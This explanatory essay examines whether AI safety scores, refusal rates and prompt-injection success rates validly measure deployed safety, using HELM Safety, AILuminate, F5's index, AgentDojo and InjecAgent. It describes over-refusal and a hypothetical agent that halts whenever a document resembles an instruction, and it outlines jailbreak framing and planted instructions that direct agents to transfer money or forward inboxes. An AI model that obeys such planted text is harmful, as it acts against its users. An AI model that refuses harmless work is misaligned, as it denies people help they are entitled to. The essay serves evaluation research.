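# Are overall safety scores and refusal rates valid measures of how safe a language model is in deployment?

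## What do a safety score and a refusal rate claim to measure?

Developers train large language models to refuse requests that would cause harm if the model answered them or acted on them through software tools. Published results on how well this training works are usually single figures. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, an attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past its defences, and an overall safety score combines several such results into one number or grade.

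Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) reports an overall harmless response rate of 96.34%, plus or minus 0.16 points. To measure this, Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and calculated the percentage of responses that did not help with the harm. This measure is slightly broader than a refusal rate because it also counts responses that steer the user somewhere safer without flatly refusing.

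At a minimum, the figure means that the model responded harmlessly to about 96% of those particular prompts. This assumes that the human or automated grader classified the responses correctly, but it is otherwise a record of what happened.

Most readers will want to conclude that the model would do about as well on similar requests in general, including ones that nobody at Anthropic wrote. That follows only if the prompts are a fair sample of a wider population of requests, and that population has to be specified. The margin of 0.16 points presumably covers chance variation among prompts of the same kind. It doesn't account for other kinds of prompts, and Anthropic's reviewers found that failures clustered in requests that users presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. The rate could well be different for a product whose users write a lot of fiction.

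Comparing two models takes still more evidence. In 2025 Anthropic took a rise from 97.27% to 98.76% to indicate that Claude Opus 4.1 "more reliably refuses" such requests than its predecessor. By the same reasoning, Opus 5 refuses less reliably than the older Opus 4.8, because it gave harmful responses to 3.66% of the prompts in the 2026 test, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8 (a score of 97.46%). Anthropic traced most of the shortfall to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 did better, behaving appropriately in 69% of them compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, but the margins of error are nine and ten points, so the difference may be due to chance. Judging which model is safer would require knowing how much each harm matters and how often each kind of conversation occurs.

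A rate of 96% is not enough to conclude that a model is safe to deploy, which is the strongest conclusion someone might draw from it. Anthropic measured the 96.34% rate through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the model, without a system prompt, the standing instructions from a product's operator. With a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the rate was 98.54%. Neither measurement included the real-time probes and monitoring that Anthropic runs in production, so neither rate exactly describes what a customer gets. Even an exact rate for the finished product would not measure how many harmful requests arrive or how much damage follows when one succeeds.

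### The basic terms

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. One example is BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes it as 542 biology prompts in three tiers of risk, from topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict to harmless ones that everybody should be able to ask about. The judge is the person, rule or model that scores the responses. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, uses two language models as judges and averages their marks on a five-point scale, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one of the leaderboard's datasets by Stewart, Botter and colleagues.

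A model that declines to help a user build a phishing site has refused. If it also declines to tell an office worker how to recognise one, that is an over-refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, which is a good reason to report both rates. Opus 5's over-refusal rate was 0.09% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. Both rates are very low, but the rate was about five times as high on claude.ai, where the model also gave fewer harmful answers.

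A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it comply with a request it should refuse, for instance by presenting a phishing request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email telling an assistant to forward the whole inbox, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

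The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security firm Gray Swan, puts the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons works in one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The rate depends on the number of attempts allowed. In Gray Swan's red-teaming figures, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (about a quarter) succeeded at least once.

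The meaning of a figure also depends on whether it describes a model or a deployed system, which is the model together with its system prompt, filters, tools, permissions, monitoring and users. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. With its safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials against flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. The version for the general public, Claude Fable 5.1, has a probe that screens all traffic for cyber content and a second model that decides what to block. On most interfaces the older Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Anthropic therefore reports no separate cyber capability results for Fable 5.1 and treats its ability on such tasks as that of Opus 4.8. A buyer would learn very little about the product from the underlying model's score.

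### Validity and reliability

Exam designers have a similar problem. A mark records a candidate's answers to some questions on one day, but an examining board wants to conclude from it that the candidate can practise medicine. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argued that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not of the test or the score itself. Whoever proposes the interpretation should set out the inferences behind it and check each one, and more ambitious claims need more support.

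*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences: from an observation to a score (scoring), from the score to performance in the test setting as a whole (generalisation), then to performance in the real world (extrapolation), and finally to a decision (implications). The possible readings of Anthropic's 96.34% fit this scheme fairly well, except that comparison is not a separate step. One can compare two models' scores, general test performance or behaviour in use, and each comparison needs the relevant inference to hold for both models.

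On this account, the same number can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Anthropic can reasonably use its test to notice that a new model says too much about disordered eating. A school that wants to give pupils access to the model needs a different argument for relying on the test, and that argument might fail for longer conversations. In Anthropic's child-safety results, Opus 5 responded harmlessly through the API to 100% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately in only 86% of longer conversations.

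Stewart and colleagues use a stricter account of validity than Kane's. They take it from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. On this account, whether there is a single tendency to refuse harmful requests is an empirical question. The two accounts may be less opposed in practice than they sound, since anyone who reads a higher score as "refuses more consistently" already assumes that the score reflects a real tendency.

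Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and a reliable measurement can still be worthless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two graders would agree on every response, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

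Safety tests can also be unreliable. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most of the models it tracked held steady, but the share of BioTIER's benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A jump that large may not be noise. If the developer had loosened a filter, the test worked properly and the earlier figure was out of date. Rerunning the prompts alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

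### What the observed rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers who measure attack success rates go straight from a loose notion of safety to prompts, judges and percentages, and never say what the percentages estimate. The same argument applies to refusal rates, because the share of undisguised harmful requests that a model complies with is itself an attack success rate.

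They propose that an evaluator begin with a threat model, which has three components. The success criteria, *s*, define which responses count as undesirable. The goal distribution, 𝒟, specifies which harmful requests are in scope and how likely each one is. The constraints, 𝒞, specify what the attacker knows and may do, such as whether he can send one message or hold a long conversation. For example, a bank testing an assistant for its customers might define success as a response that reveals another customer's details, take its goals from real requests by fraudsters, and allow the attacker a single message with no inside knowledge.

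The threat model settles the estimand, which is the quantity in the world that the evaluator wants to know. With one attempt per goal and no disguise on the prompts, it is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from 𝒟,

where *L*(*P*) is the system's response to the prompt *P*, and *s* equals 1 when that response truly meets the success criteria. Nobody can observe α. The evaluator has a list of *n* prompts and a judge *J*, and computes

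ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*L*(*Pᵢ*), *Pᵢ*),

the fraction of prompts on the list whose responses the judge marks as successes. The list stands in for 𝒟 and the judge for *s*, in both cases imperfectly. Where the observed rate is a poor estimate of α, the paper speaks of measurement error. A conceptual gap is a different failing, in which α itself captures safety badly. The bank could estimate its α to three decimal places and still not know whether the assistant gives customers ruinous advice.

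Anthropic's test fits this scheme, with 3.66% as the observed rate. The criteria are roughly that the response helps with the harm, and the constraint is a single message. The goal distribution is the hardest part to specify. The prompt set covers sixteen policy areas and seven languages, but a company would still need to know how closely that mix resembles what its own users send.

Chouldechova and colleagues use clinical trials to explain when two rates are comparable. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. But claiming that the new treatment is superior means inferring something about patients outside the trial, for which one would want at least a significance test. It also means judging that three-year survival is the right indicator, when side effects,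 cost and access might matter too, and a significance test can't settle that.

Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old. A larger trial would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers estimate different things. The comparison lacks conceptual coherence, which requires that comparing the estimands (the quantities being estimated) would support the claim. A medical study is unlikely to make this mistake, but the paper describes an equivalent one in published jailbreak research, where one team compared the best of 392 sampled responses under its own method with a single response under a rival's.

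Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes comparisons of AI models, launched a Safety Index in December 2026. According to the launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026), the firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints. Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download, and the firm runs these locally without safety classifiers. Its reason is that a motivated attacker would use each model this way. The comparison seems coherent for that threat model, but it estimates the wrong quantity for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters.

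The other condition is measurement validity, which requires each observed rate to be a sound measurement of its estimand. Poorly chosen prompts can make a rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study whose 160 prompts supposedly violated providers' usage policies, and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and would not violate it in two. When a model answers a prompt that violates no policy, it has done nothing wrong, but the answer still counts as a successful attack. Judges can also make a rate invalid, since one that errs more often on a particular model's style of answer can make two equally safe systems look different.

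The same test can measure different things in different models, for example if a developer has put the benchmark's prompts into one model's training data. Comparisons also don't always require an identical test. To compare toxic speech in English and French, an evaluator needs one definition of toxic speech and a separate set of materials for each language.

The paper proposes coherence and validity together as a sufficient condition for a meaningful comparison. This condition is demanding, and readers often cannot check whether it is met, because the definitions of ASR that the team found in the literature were often ambiguous and the released code often omitted the calculation. The condition applies only to comparisons of rates, so a red team can show that an attack exists by finding one that works, without defining an estimand.

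### Who publishes the figures and who uses them

Developers publish figures on their own models at release, but what they report varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, has separate sections on challenging prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injection. VentureBeat, comparing models current in early 2026, found that Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models but not absolute attack success rates for each type of product. The security firm Gray Swan has reports on 78 models. It also tests unreleased safeguards for Anthropic, one of the developers it rates, but says in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* that it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. Stewart and colleagues note that benchmark scores influence pre-deployment evaluations, procurement guidelines and model cards.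 Artificial Analysis combines five evaluations into one index score, which it hopes decision-makers will use to choose a model.

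## How is an overall safety score calculated?

An index score like that comes at the end of a longer calculation. The evaluator starts with a list of hazards, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons, and writes or borrows prompts for each. The model responds to the prompts, and a judge marks every response, either as harmful or harmless or on a scale. Averaging the marks within each hazard *h* gives a rate *r*ₕ. To turn the rates into one number, the evaluator often takes a mean,

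*S* = Σ *w*ₕ *r*ₕ,

with weights *w*ₕ that add up to 1. The weights limit how much any one hazard can matter. If two models differ by 10 points on weapons and tie on everything else, and weapons carry a fifth of the weight, the overall scores differ by 2 points. Equal weights may look neutral, but they amount to a claim that a point on one hazard is worth the same as a point on any other.

### HELM Safety

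Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models created HELM Safety in 2024. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *HELM Safety* that developers were then reporting results on narrow and differing sets of safety benchmarks. The team picked five existing datasets to cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

| Dataset | Size in 2024 | What the model receives |
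|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | Multiple-choice questions that invite a social stereotype |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 | Attacks from earlier red-teaming conversations |
| XSTest | 450 | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound alarming |
| HarmBench | 321 | Harmful requests, for example for phishing emails |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Short, blatantly harmful requests |

Suppose a HarmBench prompt asks for an email persuading a named woman to click a link, and the model writes a weak one. If the two judges (Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o in the original version) give it 4 and 3 on their five-point scale, the average is 3.5, which becomes 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's HarmBench score is the mean over all the HarmBench prompts. BBQ needs no judges because each question has a correct answer. Its score is the share of questions the model gets right. The overall score is the unweighted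 mean of the five dataset scores, and the best possible score is 1.

Because responses can earn partial marks, a HarmBench score of 0.98 doesn't mean that the model refused 98% of requests. Two models that would behave quite differently in deployment could both score 0.98. One might get the lowest mark on 2% of its responses and the other might fall one mark short of the highest on 8%, with all their remaining responses earning the highest mark.

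The overall score is an unweighted mean across datasets, so each prompt in a smaller dataset counts for more. One wholly harmful response on SimpleSafetyTests lowers the score by 0.002, and one on HarmBench, which has more prompts, lowers it by about 0.0006. The score also includes XSTest, which tests for over-refusal, so a model can raise its safety score by agreeing to explain how to kill a computer process. That is sensible behaviour, but most people would not expect a safety score to include it.

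Averaging also makes large differences look small. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 on HarmBench and Mixtral Instruct, an open-weight model, scored 0.451. HarmBench makes up a fifth of the total, so this gap of 0.53 adds only about 0.11 to the difference between their overall scores.

Those models are long out of date, but the same thing happens in later versions of the leaderboard. *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists scores from version 1.16.0, released in October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 overall and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.84, but on HarmBench they scored 0.98 and 0.40. All six models with results averaged between about 0.95 and 0.98 on the other four datasets, so most of the variation in the overall score came from HarmBench, where differences between models are reduced to a fifth of their size when the five datasets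 are averaged. The overall ranking matched the HarmBench ranking except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which were about a hundredth apart on either measure, changed places.

The difference between GPT-5 and Grok-4 is much larger on HELM AIR, a second Stanford leaderboard whose risk categories come from developers' policies and from regulations. GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Grok-4 scored 0.40, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). These averages match a plain mean of four category scores, so both leaderboards appear to combine scores the same way. The gap is wider on HELM AIR because Grok-4 did badly in all four categories, from 0.30 on system and operational risks to 0.51 on content safety, and no easy tests raised its average.

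Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety can't be used to designate a model as safe, because it doesn't cover every risk or examine any of them in enough depth, and that the best-performing models are still very likely to behave unsafely. A low score, or even a single failure, can be more informative than a high score. For example, Llama 3 70B refused all but one of the requests in SimpleSafetyTests, but in that one case it wrote an email persuading strangers to give the sender money.

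The leaderboard has grown from 24 models to 81 in version 1.17.0, and its operators no longer seem to use the largest datasets in full. Stanford AIMS, a laboratory that catalogues test responses, lists 999 questions for *BBQ*, 995 prompts for *Anthropic Red Team* and 400 for *HarmBench*. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests, but the leaderboard's score is based on sending them undisguised. Kaiyom and colleagues also tested a few models with attacked versions, and the models scored lower on those. The laboratory marks all five datasets as saturated, the other two being *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*. For HarmBench this presumably refers to the best models, since Grok-4 still scored 0.40 in late 2025.

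### AILuminate's relative grades

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, reports the overall result of its AILuminate benchmark as a grade instead of a number. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) want the grade to help non-technical people answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a system. They claim much more for their grade than Stanford's team claims for HELM Safety, but they also warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

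Version 1.0 covers twelve hazards, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and privacy. A written standard defines what counts as a violation for each hazard, and some of these definitions are narrower than the hazard's name suggests. Under "specialized advice", a response about medicine, law, finance or elections is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, and MLCommons tells its annotators not to check whether the advice is true. A response that gave the wrong dose of a drug would therefore pass if it also suggested seeing a doctor.

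Three outside suppliers wrote most of the 24,000 English prompts. Half are a practice set for developers. MLCommons keeps the other half, the official set, secret so that developers can't tune their models to it. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts are written as if by a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others as if by a user who adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None are written as if by an expert attacker, who would get substantially more unsafe responses, according to Ghosh and colleagues. They write that a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

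MLCommons uses an ensemble of language models to classify each response as violating or not. It fine-tuned some of them on human labels and gave the others, which are general-purpose models, instructions for the task. It does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their outputs. This is a reasonable precaution, because a developer who had the ensemble could use it to screen a product's responses and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe product. But it also prevents outsiders from recomputing a grade. HELM Safety's prompts, by contrast, are public, so a developer could train on them.

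The score is the percentage of responses that the ensemble labels as violating. With equal numbers of prompts per hazard, this equals the unweighted mean of the twelve hazard rates. MLCommons then divides the score by a reference system's score and converts the ratio into one of five grades. The last two columns below apply the published cut-offs to two invented references.

| Grade | Ratio to the reference | Violating responses, reference at 2.4% | Violating responses, reference at 1.0% |
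|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Does not apply | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | 0.5 or less | Up to 1.2% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.2% to 3.6% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to below 3 | 3.6% to 7.2% | 1.5% to 3.0% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 7.2% or more | 3.0% or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their two scores. Suppose these systems give violating responses to 1.8% and 2.4% of the prompts. The reference is then 2.4%, and a product that gives 360 violating responses to 12,000 prompts, or 3%, has a ratio of 1.25 and a grade of Good. If someone then releases another eligible model that scores 1.2%, the reference falls to 1.8%. The product's ratio rises to 1.67 and its grade drops to Fair, even though its own rate is still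 3%. Once two eligible models reach 1%, its grade is Poor.

Ghosh and colleagues expect small models to improve and want the standard to rise with them. For a buyer choosing between products today, the grade is a fairly natural comparison with a good small model that anyone can download. It is much less useful for tracking one product over several years, unless the buyer also has the reference score for each year.

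The reference differs between hazards as well. Suppose the reference were 8% for defamation and 0.3% for weapons. A product with a violation rate of 10% for defamation and 1% for weapons would get Good for defamation and Poor for weapons. A reader who took the grades as absolute would wrongly think the product broke the rules more often on weapons.

Excellent is the only grade with an absolute cut-off, and it allows 12 violating responses out of 12,000. All 12 could be responses to weapons prompts, which would mean a violation rate of 1.2% in that category. The separate weapons grade should show this if the reader checks it as well as the overall grade. The judging also has some error, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a product's error band can cover more than one grade.

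Developers' own figures may come from a system that differs from the one they offer. MLCommons addresses this by requiring a company that advertises a grade to offer the same weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested. If the company adds a new system prompt, it must present the modified system as untested.

The benchmark is less closely connected to real use. In an appendix to the paper, MLCommons lists ways a benchmark can mislead people and records which remedies it has adopted. It had not taken prompts from deployed systems, which Ghosh and colleagues consider almost impossible for privacy reasons, or compared its prompts with those a live product receives. The list began with problems noticed during work on version 0.5, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), and later became a general register of benchmark failures called BenchRisk.

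In 2026 the safety benchmark was still at version 1.0, with the same five grades. MLCommons had added French results and a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a system's results get under attack.

### Commercial indices

Security firms also publish indices, which can be harder to break down into their components. F5, which sells software for running and protecting applications, scores models each month on its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI). Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score is meant to indicate a more secure model. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* objects to ordinary attack success rates because they count every attack equally, as if getting past a bicycle lock were the same as compromising nuclear launch codes.

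This objection is fair and applies to any count of violating responses, including AILuminate's. F5 addresses it by considering how severe a successful attack is, how complex it has to be, and the model's "defensive breaking point", meaning the path of least resistance and the minimum computing resources that a successful attack needs.

F5 discloses these ingredients and describes a library that gains more than 10,000 attack prompts a month. F5's *LLM evaluation* (2025), written by a product marketing manager, says the company publishes its scoring methodologies. But neither article gives a formula, the weights, the prompts used for a particular score or the identity of the judge. A reader can't work out how F5 weighs severity against complexity, or whether one catastrophic failure would outweigh many trivial ones.

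The missing details matter because the scores can change abruptly. F5 (2026) gave xAI's Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July, and F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap Security Is Not* (2026) gave it 70.28 in August. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 rose from 46.58 to 74.65 and Claude Sonnet 5 from 93.08 to 97.62. F5 mentions no change of method in the August article. Developers can update a model that they serve through an API, which might explain one or two of the jumps, but GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, and published weights don't change by themselves. F5 probably changed the attacks, the judging, the formula or the way it ran the models.

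Comparing scores across the two months could easily mislead a reader. Grok 4.5 entered the index in August at 45.20, which F5 presented as a fall from Grok 4.3's 70.28. A buyer who compared the new score with July's figure of 16.25 would have thought that xAI had nearly tripled its model's security.

F5's *How CISOs can measure AI security risk* (2026), an article for chief information security officers, recommends the index for choosing models and governing vendors. It reports a 78-point gap between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and concludes that knowing a model's name is not enough. The evidence from July and August suggests that a buyer also needs to know the date of the score.

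The company also sells products that worrying scores could lead people to buy. When F5 (2026) announced the leaderboards in February, it promoted them together with AI Guardrails, which controls how a model interacts with users and data, and AI Red Team, which attacks a customer's system to find weaknesses. This commercial interest is a reason to want to see the formula, but it doesn't make the scores wrong, and F5's experience of attacking AI systems may make it good at measuring their defences.

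In July, F5 noted that the models most resistant to one published jailbreak also ranked highest on CASI, and took this as a sign that the score "measures something real". However, F5 had added that jailbreak to its test suite the same month, so some of the agreement may arise because the jailbreak counts toward the score.

Other indices combine different measures. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, bases its model risk score on six pillars, which include reputation and transparency as well as safety and security (Reavis, 2025, *RiskRubric*). Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI* averages scores for resistance to prompt injection, data protection and factual accuracy. GPT-5 scores 83 out of 100 and Grok-4 scores 79. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 4 points on Superagent's index, 14 on HELM Safety and 53 on HELM AIR. All three indices appear to be plain averages, so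 most of the disagreement must come from what they average.

### How the combining rule can decide the winner

Two evaluators who agree about every prompt and every judgment can still disagree about which model is safer if they use different rules to combine the results. The table below shows invented violation rates for two models on four hazards with equal numbers of prompts, followed by the results under four such rules. Lower percentages are better.

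| Hazard or rule | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1% | 6% | A |
| Self-harm | 3% | 1% | B |
| Fraud | 4% | 1% | B |
| Sexual content | 4% | 2% | B |
| Unweighted mean | 3.0% | 2.5% | B |
| Weighted mean (weapons 40%, others 20% each) | 2.6% | 3.2% | A |
| Worst category | 4% | 6% | A |
| AILuminate's cut-offs, reference at 2.2% | Good | Good | Tie |

Model B leads under the unweighted mean because its better results on three hazards outweigh its much worse result on weapons. Model A takes the lead if the weight on weapons rises from the default 25% to more than about 32%. Testing the models cannot determine whether 25% or 40% is the right weight. If the weights reflected how often a product's users make each kind of request and how much harm a bad response does, the weighted mean would roughly estimate expected harm.

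A relative grade for the overall score divides both models' means by the same reference, so it can't reverse their order. But it can make a difference between them disappear or look larger. With the reference at 2.2%, both models are Good. If the reference improves to 2.0%, Model A drops to Fair and Model B stays at Good.

The worst-category rule makes most sense when an attacker can choose which hazard to pursue, since a model's refusing to help with fraud doesn't make it harder to get help with weapons. The research organisation FAR.AI takes a similar approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A model therefore gets no credit for doing well on unrelated harms.

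This rule has a weakness: its result depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. If the table combined weapons and fraud into one category, Model B's rate there would be 3.5%, and its worst result would be better than Model A's 4% on sexual content. Model B would then rank above Model A, even though neither model's responses had changed.

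## How is a prompt-injection rate calculated?

A single rate also depends on choices like those that can reverse a ranking of overall scores. Two firms could test the same agent against the same planted instructions and publish rates of 3% and 30% without either making a mistake, because they counted different things.

An agent is a language model that can use tools such as an inbox, a browser or a bank account. The US standards agency NIST calls prompt injection against an agent "agent hijacking". To test an agent's resistance to hijacking, evaluators give it a task, plant an attacker's instruction where it will read it, and then check whether the attack achieved its goal.

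### The user's task and the attacker's goal

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, simulates an office suite, a chat workspace, a travel service and a bank, and fills them with invented emails, files and transactions. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to produce 629 test cases.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the evaluator has added a line to the file telling the agent to transfer money to an attacker's account. The agent has to open the file to pay the bill, so it will read the added line. The simulated bank carries out whatever tool calls the agent makes. When the agent stops, one program checks whether the bill has been paid and another checks whether any money went to the attacker. Both programs use the state of the accounts, so no judge has to interpret what the agent wrote.

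InjecAgent, which Qiusi Zhan and colleagues also released in 2024, starts each test partway through a task. It gives the agent the user's request, a first tool call and the result of that call, which already contains the planted instruction. The evaluator then checks what the agent does next. Combining 17 user tasks with 62 attacker goals gives 1,054 cases. Some attacks do harm in one step, such as unlocking a door. Others involve stealing data, and these succeed only if the agent both fetches the private data and sends it to the attacker.

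This takes less work than simulating a whole bank, and it ensures that every agent sees the planted text. But the test ends before the agent can finish the user's job, so it can't show whether a resistant agent is also useful. AgentDojo can measure this, and it may make a large difference. The table below gives invented results for two agents on 100 cases each.

| Outcome | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
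| Agent finishes the user's task and the attack fails | 30 | 88 |
| Agent does not finish the task and the attack fails | 68 | 7 |
| Attack succeeds | 2 | 5 |

Agent X has a lower attack success rate than Agent Y, 2% against 5%. This might be because Agent X stops work whenever a document contains anything resembling an instruction, or because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. Most companies would prefer Agent Y, unless a single successful attack would be ruinous.

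AgentDojo reports three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack, the share it completes correctly under attack without doing anything the attacker wanted, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. The first figure is needed for comparison, because an agent that completes 30% of its tasks under attack may complete only 32% without one. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a business would also succeed if the agent stopped working.

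The same applies to products that defend agents. According to VentureBeat, Meta tested its LlamaFirewall defences on AgentDojo and found that they reduced the attack success rate, which was 17.6% without them. A buyer would also want to know how many of the 97 tasks the agent still completed with the defences on, since a filter that blocked every document would reduce the rate to zero.

Evaluators also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and also hid it from the user. An agent that transferred the money and then mentioned the transfer would have resisted the attack under this rule but failed under AgentDojo's check of the account. The stricter rule is reasonable because a user who is told about a transfer may be able to reverse it, but it should produce lower rates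 than AgentDojo's for the same behaviour.

### Runs that break down

Agents often fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. They write tool calls that the software can't read, repeat themselves until they reach the step limit, or reach the limit on text length. The evaluator has to decide how to treat these runs when calculating the rate.

Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 200 runs and 80 of the other runs break down. If the evaluator counts the broken runs as resisted, the attack success rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. If the evaluator drops them, the rate is 20 out of 120, or about 17%. InjecAgent reports both rates.

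Counting broken runs as resisted makes unreliable agents look safer than they are. A check of the final state does this automatically, because an agent that stops early has usually not had time to do any harm. Dropping the runs assumes that attacks would have succeeded in them at the same rate as in the rest, which is doubtful if long or confusing planted texts made the agent break down. Without that assumption, the 80 broken runs could have added anywhere from 0 to 80 successful attacks, so the true rate for a working agent could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. If a server failure was the cause, the evaluator can repeat the run. Otherwise, a reader needs to know the number of broken runs as well as the rate.

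### Three rates with one name

Most published tests attack each scenario more than once, and this creates the largest differences between figures. Let *X*ᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt *j* in scenario *i* succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, with *N* scenarios and *k* attempts at each. The per-attempt rate is

(1/*Nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ,

which is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate within *k* attempts is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ,

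which is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an evaluator makes 15 attempts at each of 10 scenarios, and 6 of the 150 attempts succeed. The per-attempt rate is 4%. If all six successes came in the same scenario, the rate within 15 attempts is 10%. If they came in six different scenarios, it is 60%.

Evaluators use the second formula to calculate the rate against an adaptive attacker. This attacker changes each attempt based on how the agent responded to the previous one, so the attempts are no longer repeated draws from a fixed collection. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou criticises existing benchmarks because their attacks don't adapt. Real attackers can also change their approach more than once, and most of the 15 models that Cisco tested did worse in longer conversations than against single messages, according to SC Media's *Cisco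 study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

One competition can produce several different rates. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in an event that Gray Swan organised. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports more than 62,000 successes, about 3.4% of attempts. It also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, which must have a different denominator. On a subset of the attacks, models violated their policies in 20% to 60% of cases after one query and in nearly all cases after ten. Every model failed at least once in every category of attack, so the rate by that measure was 100%.

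The models in that event are now old, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing a product. They do show that the phrase "attack success rate" means little on its own, and that the choice of attacks affects the result. The organisers built the subset as a benchmark of high-quality attacks, which is probably why one query from it succeeded so much more often than one attempt by an ordinary participant.

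### What happens when an attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The chance that an attack works at least once rises quickly with the number of attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, that chance is 10% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100.

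Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, provide a test of the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. VentureBeat describes these figures as results from coding environments, while The Decoder attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder is probably right, because it gives rival models' results alongside the figures, and Anthropic lists the Gray Swan benchmark for tool use separately from its tests of coding agents.

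| Attempts | Reported rate | Prediction if every scenario has *p* = 4.7% | Prediction from a mixture of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

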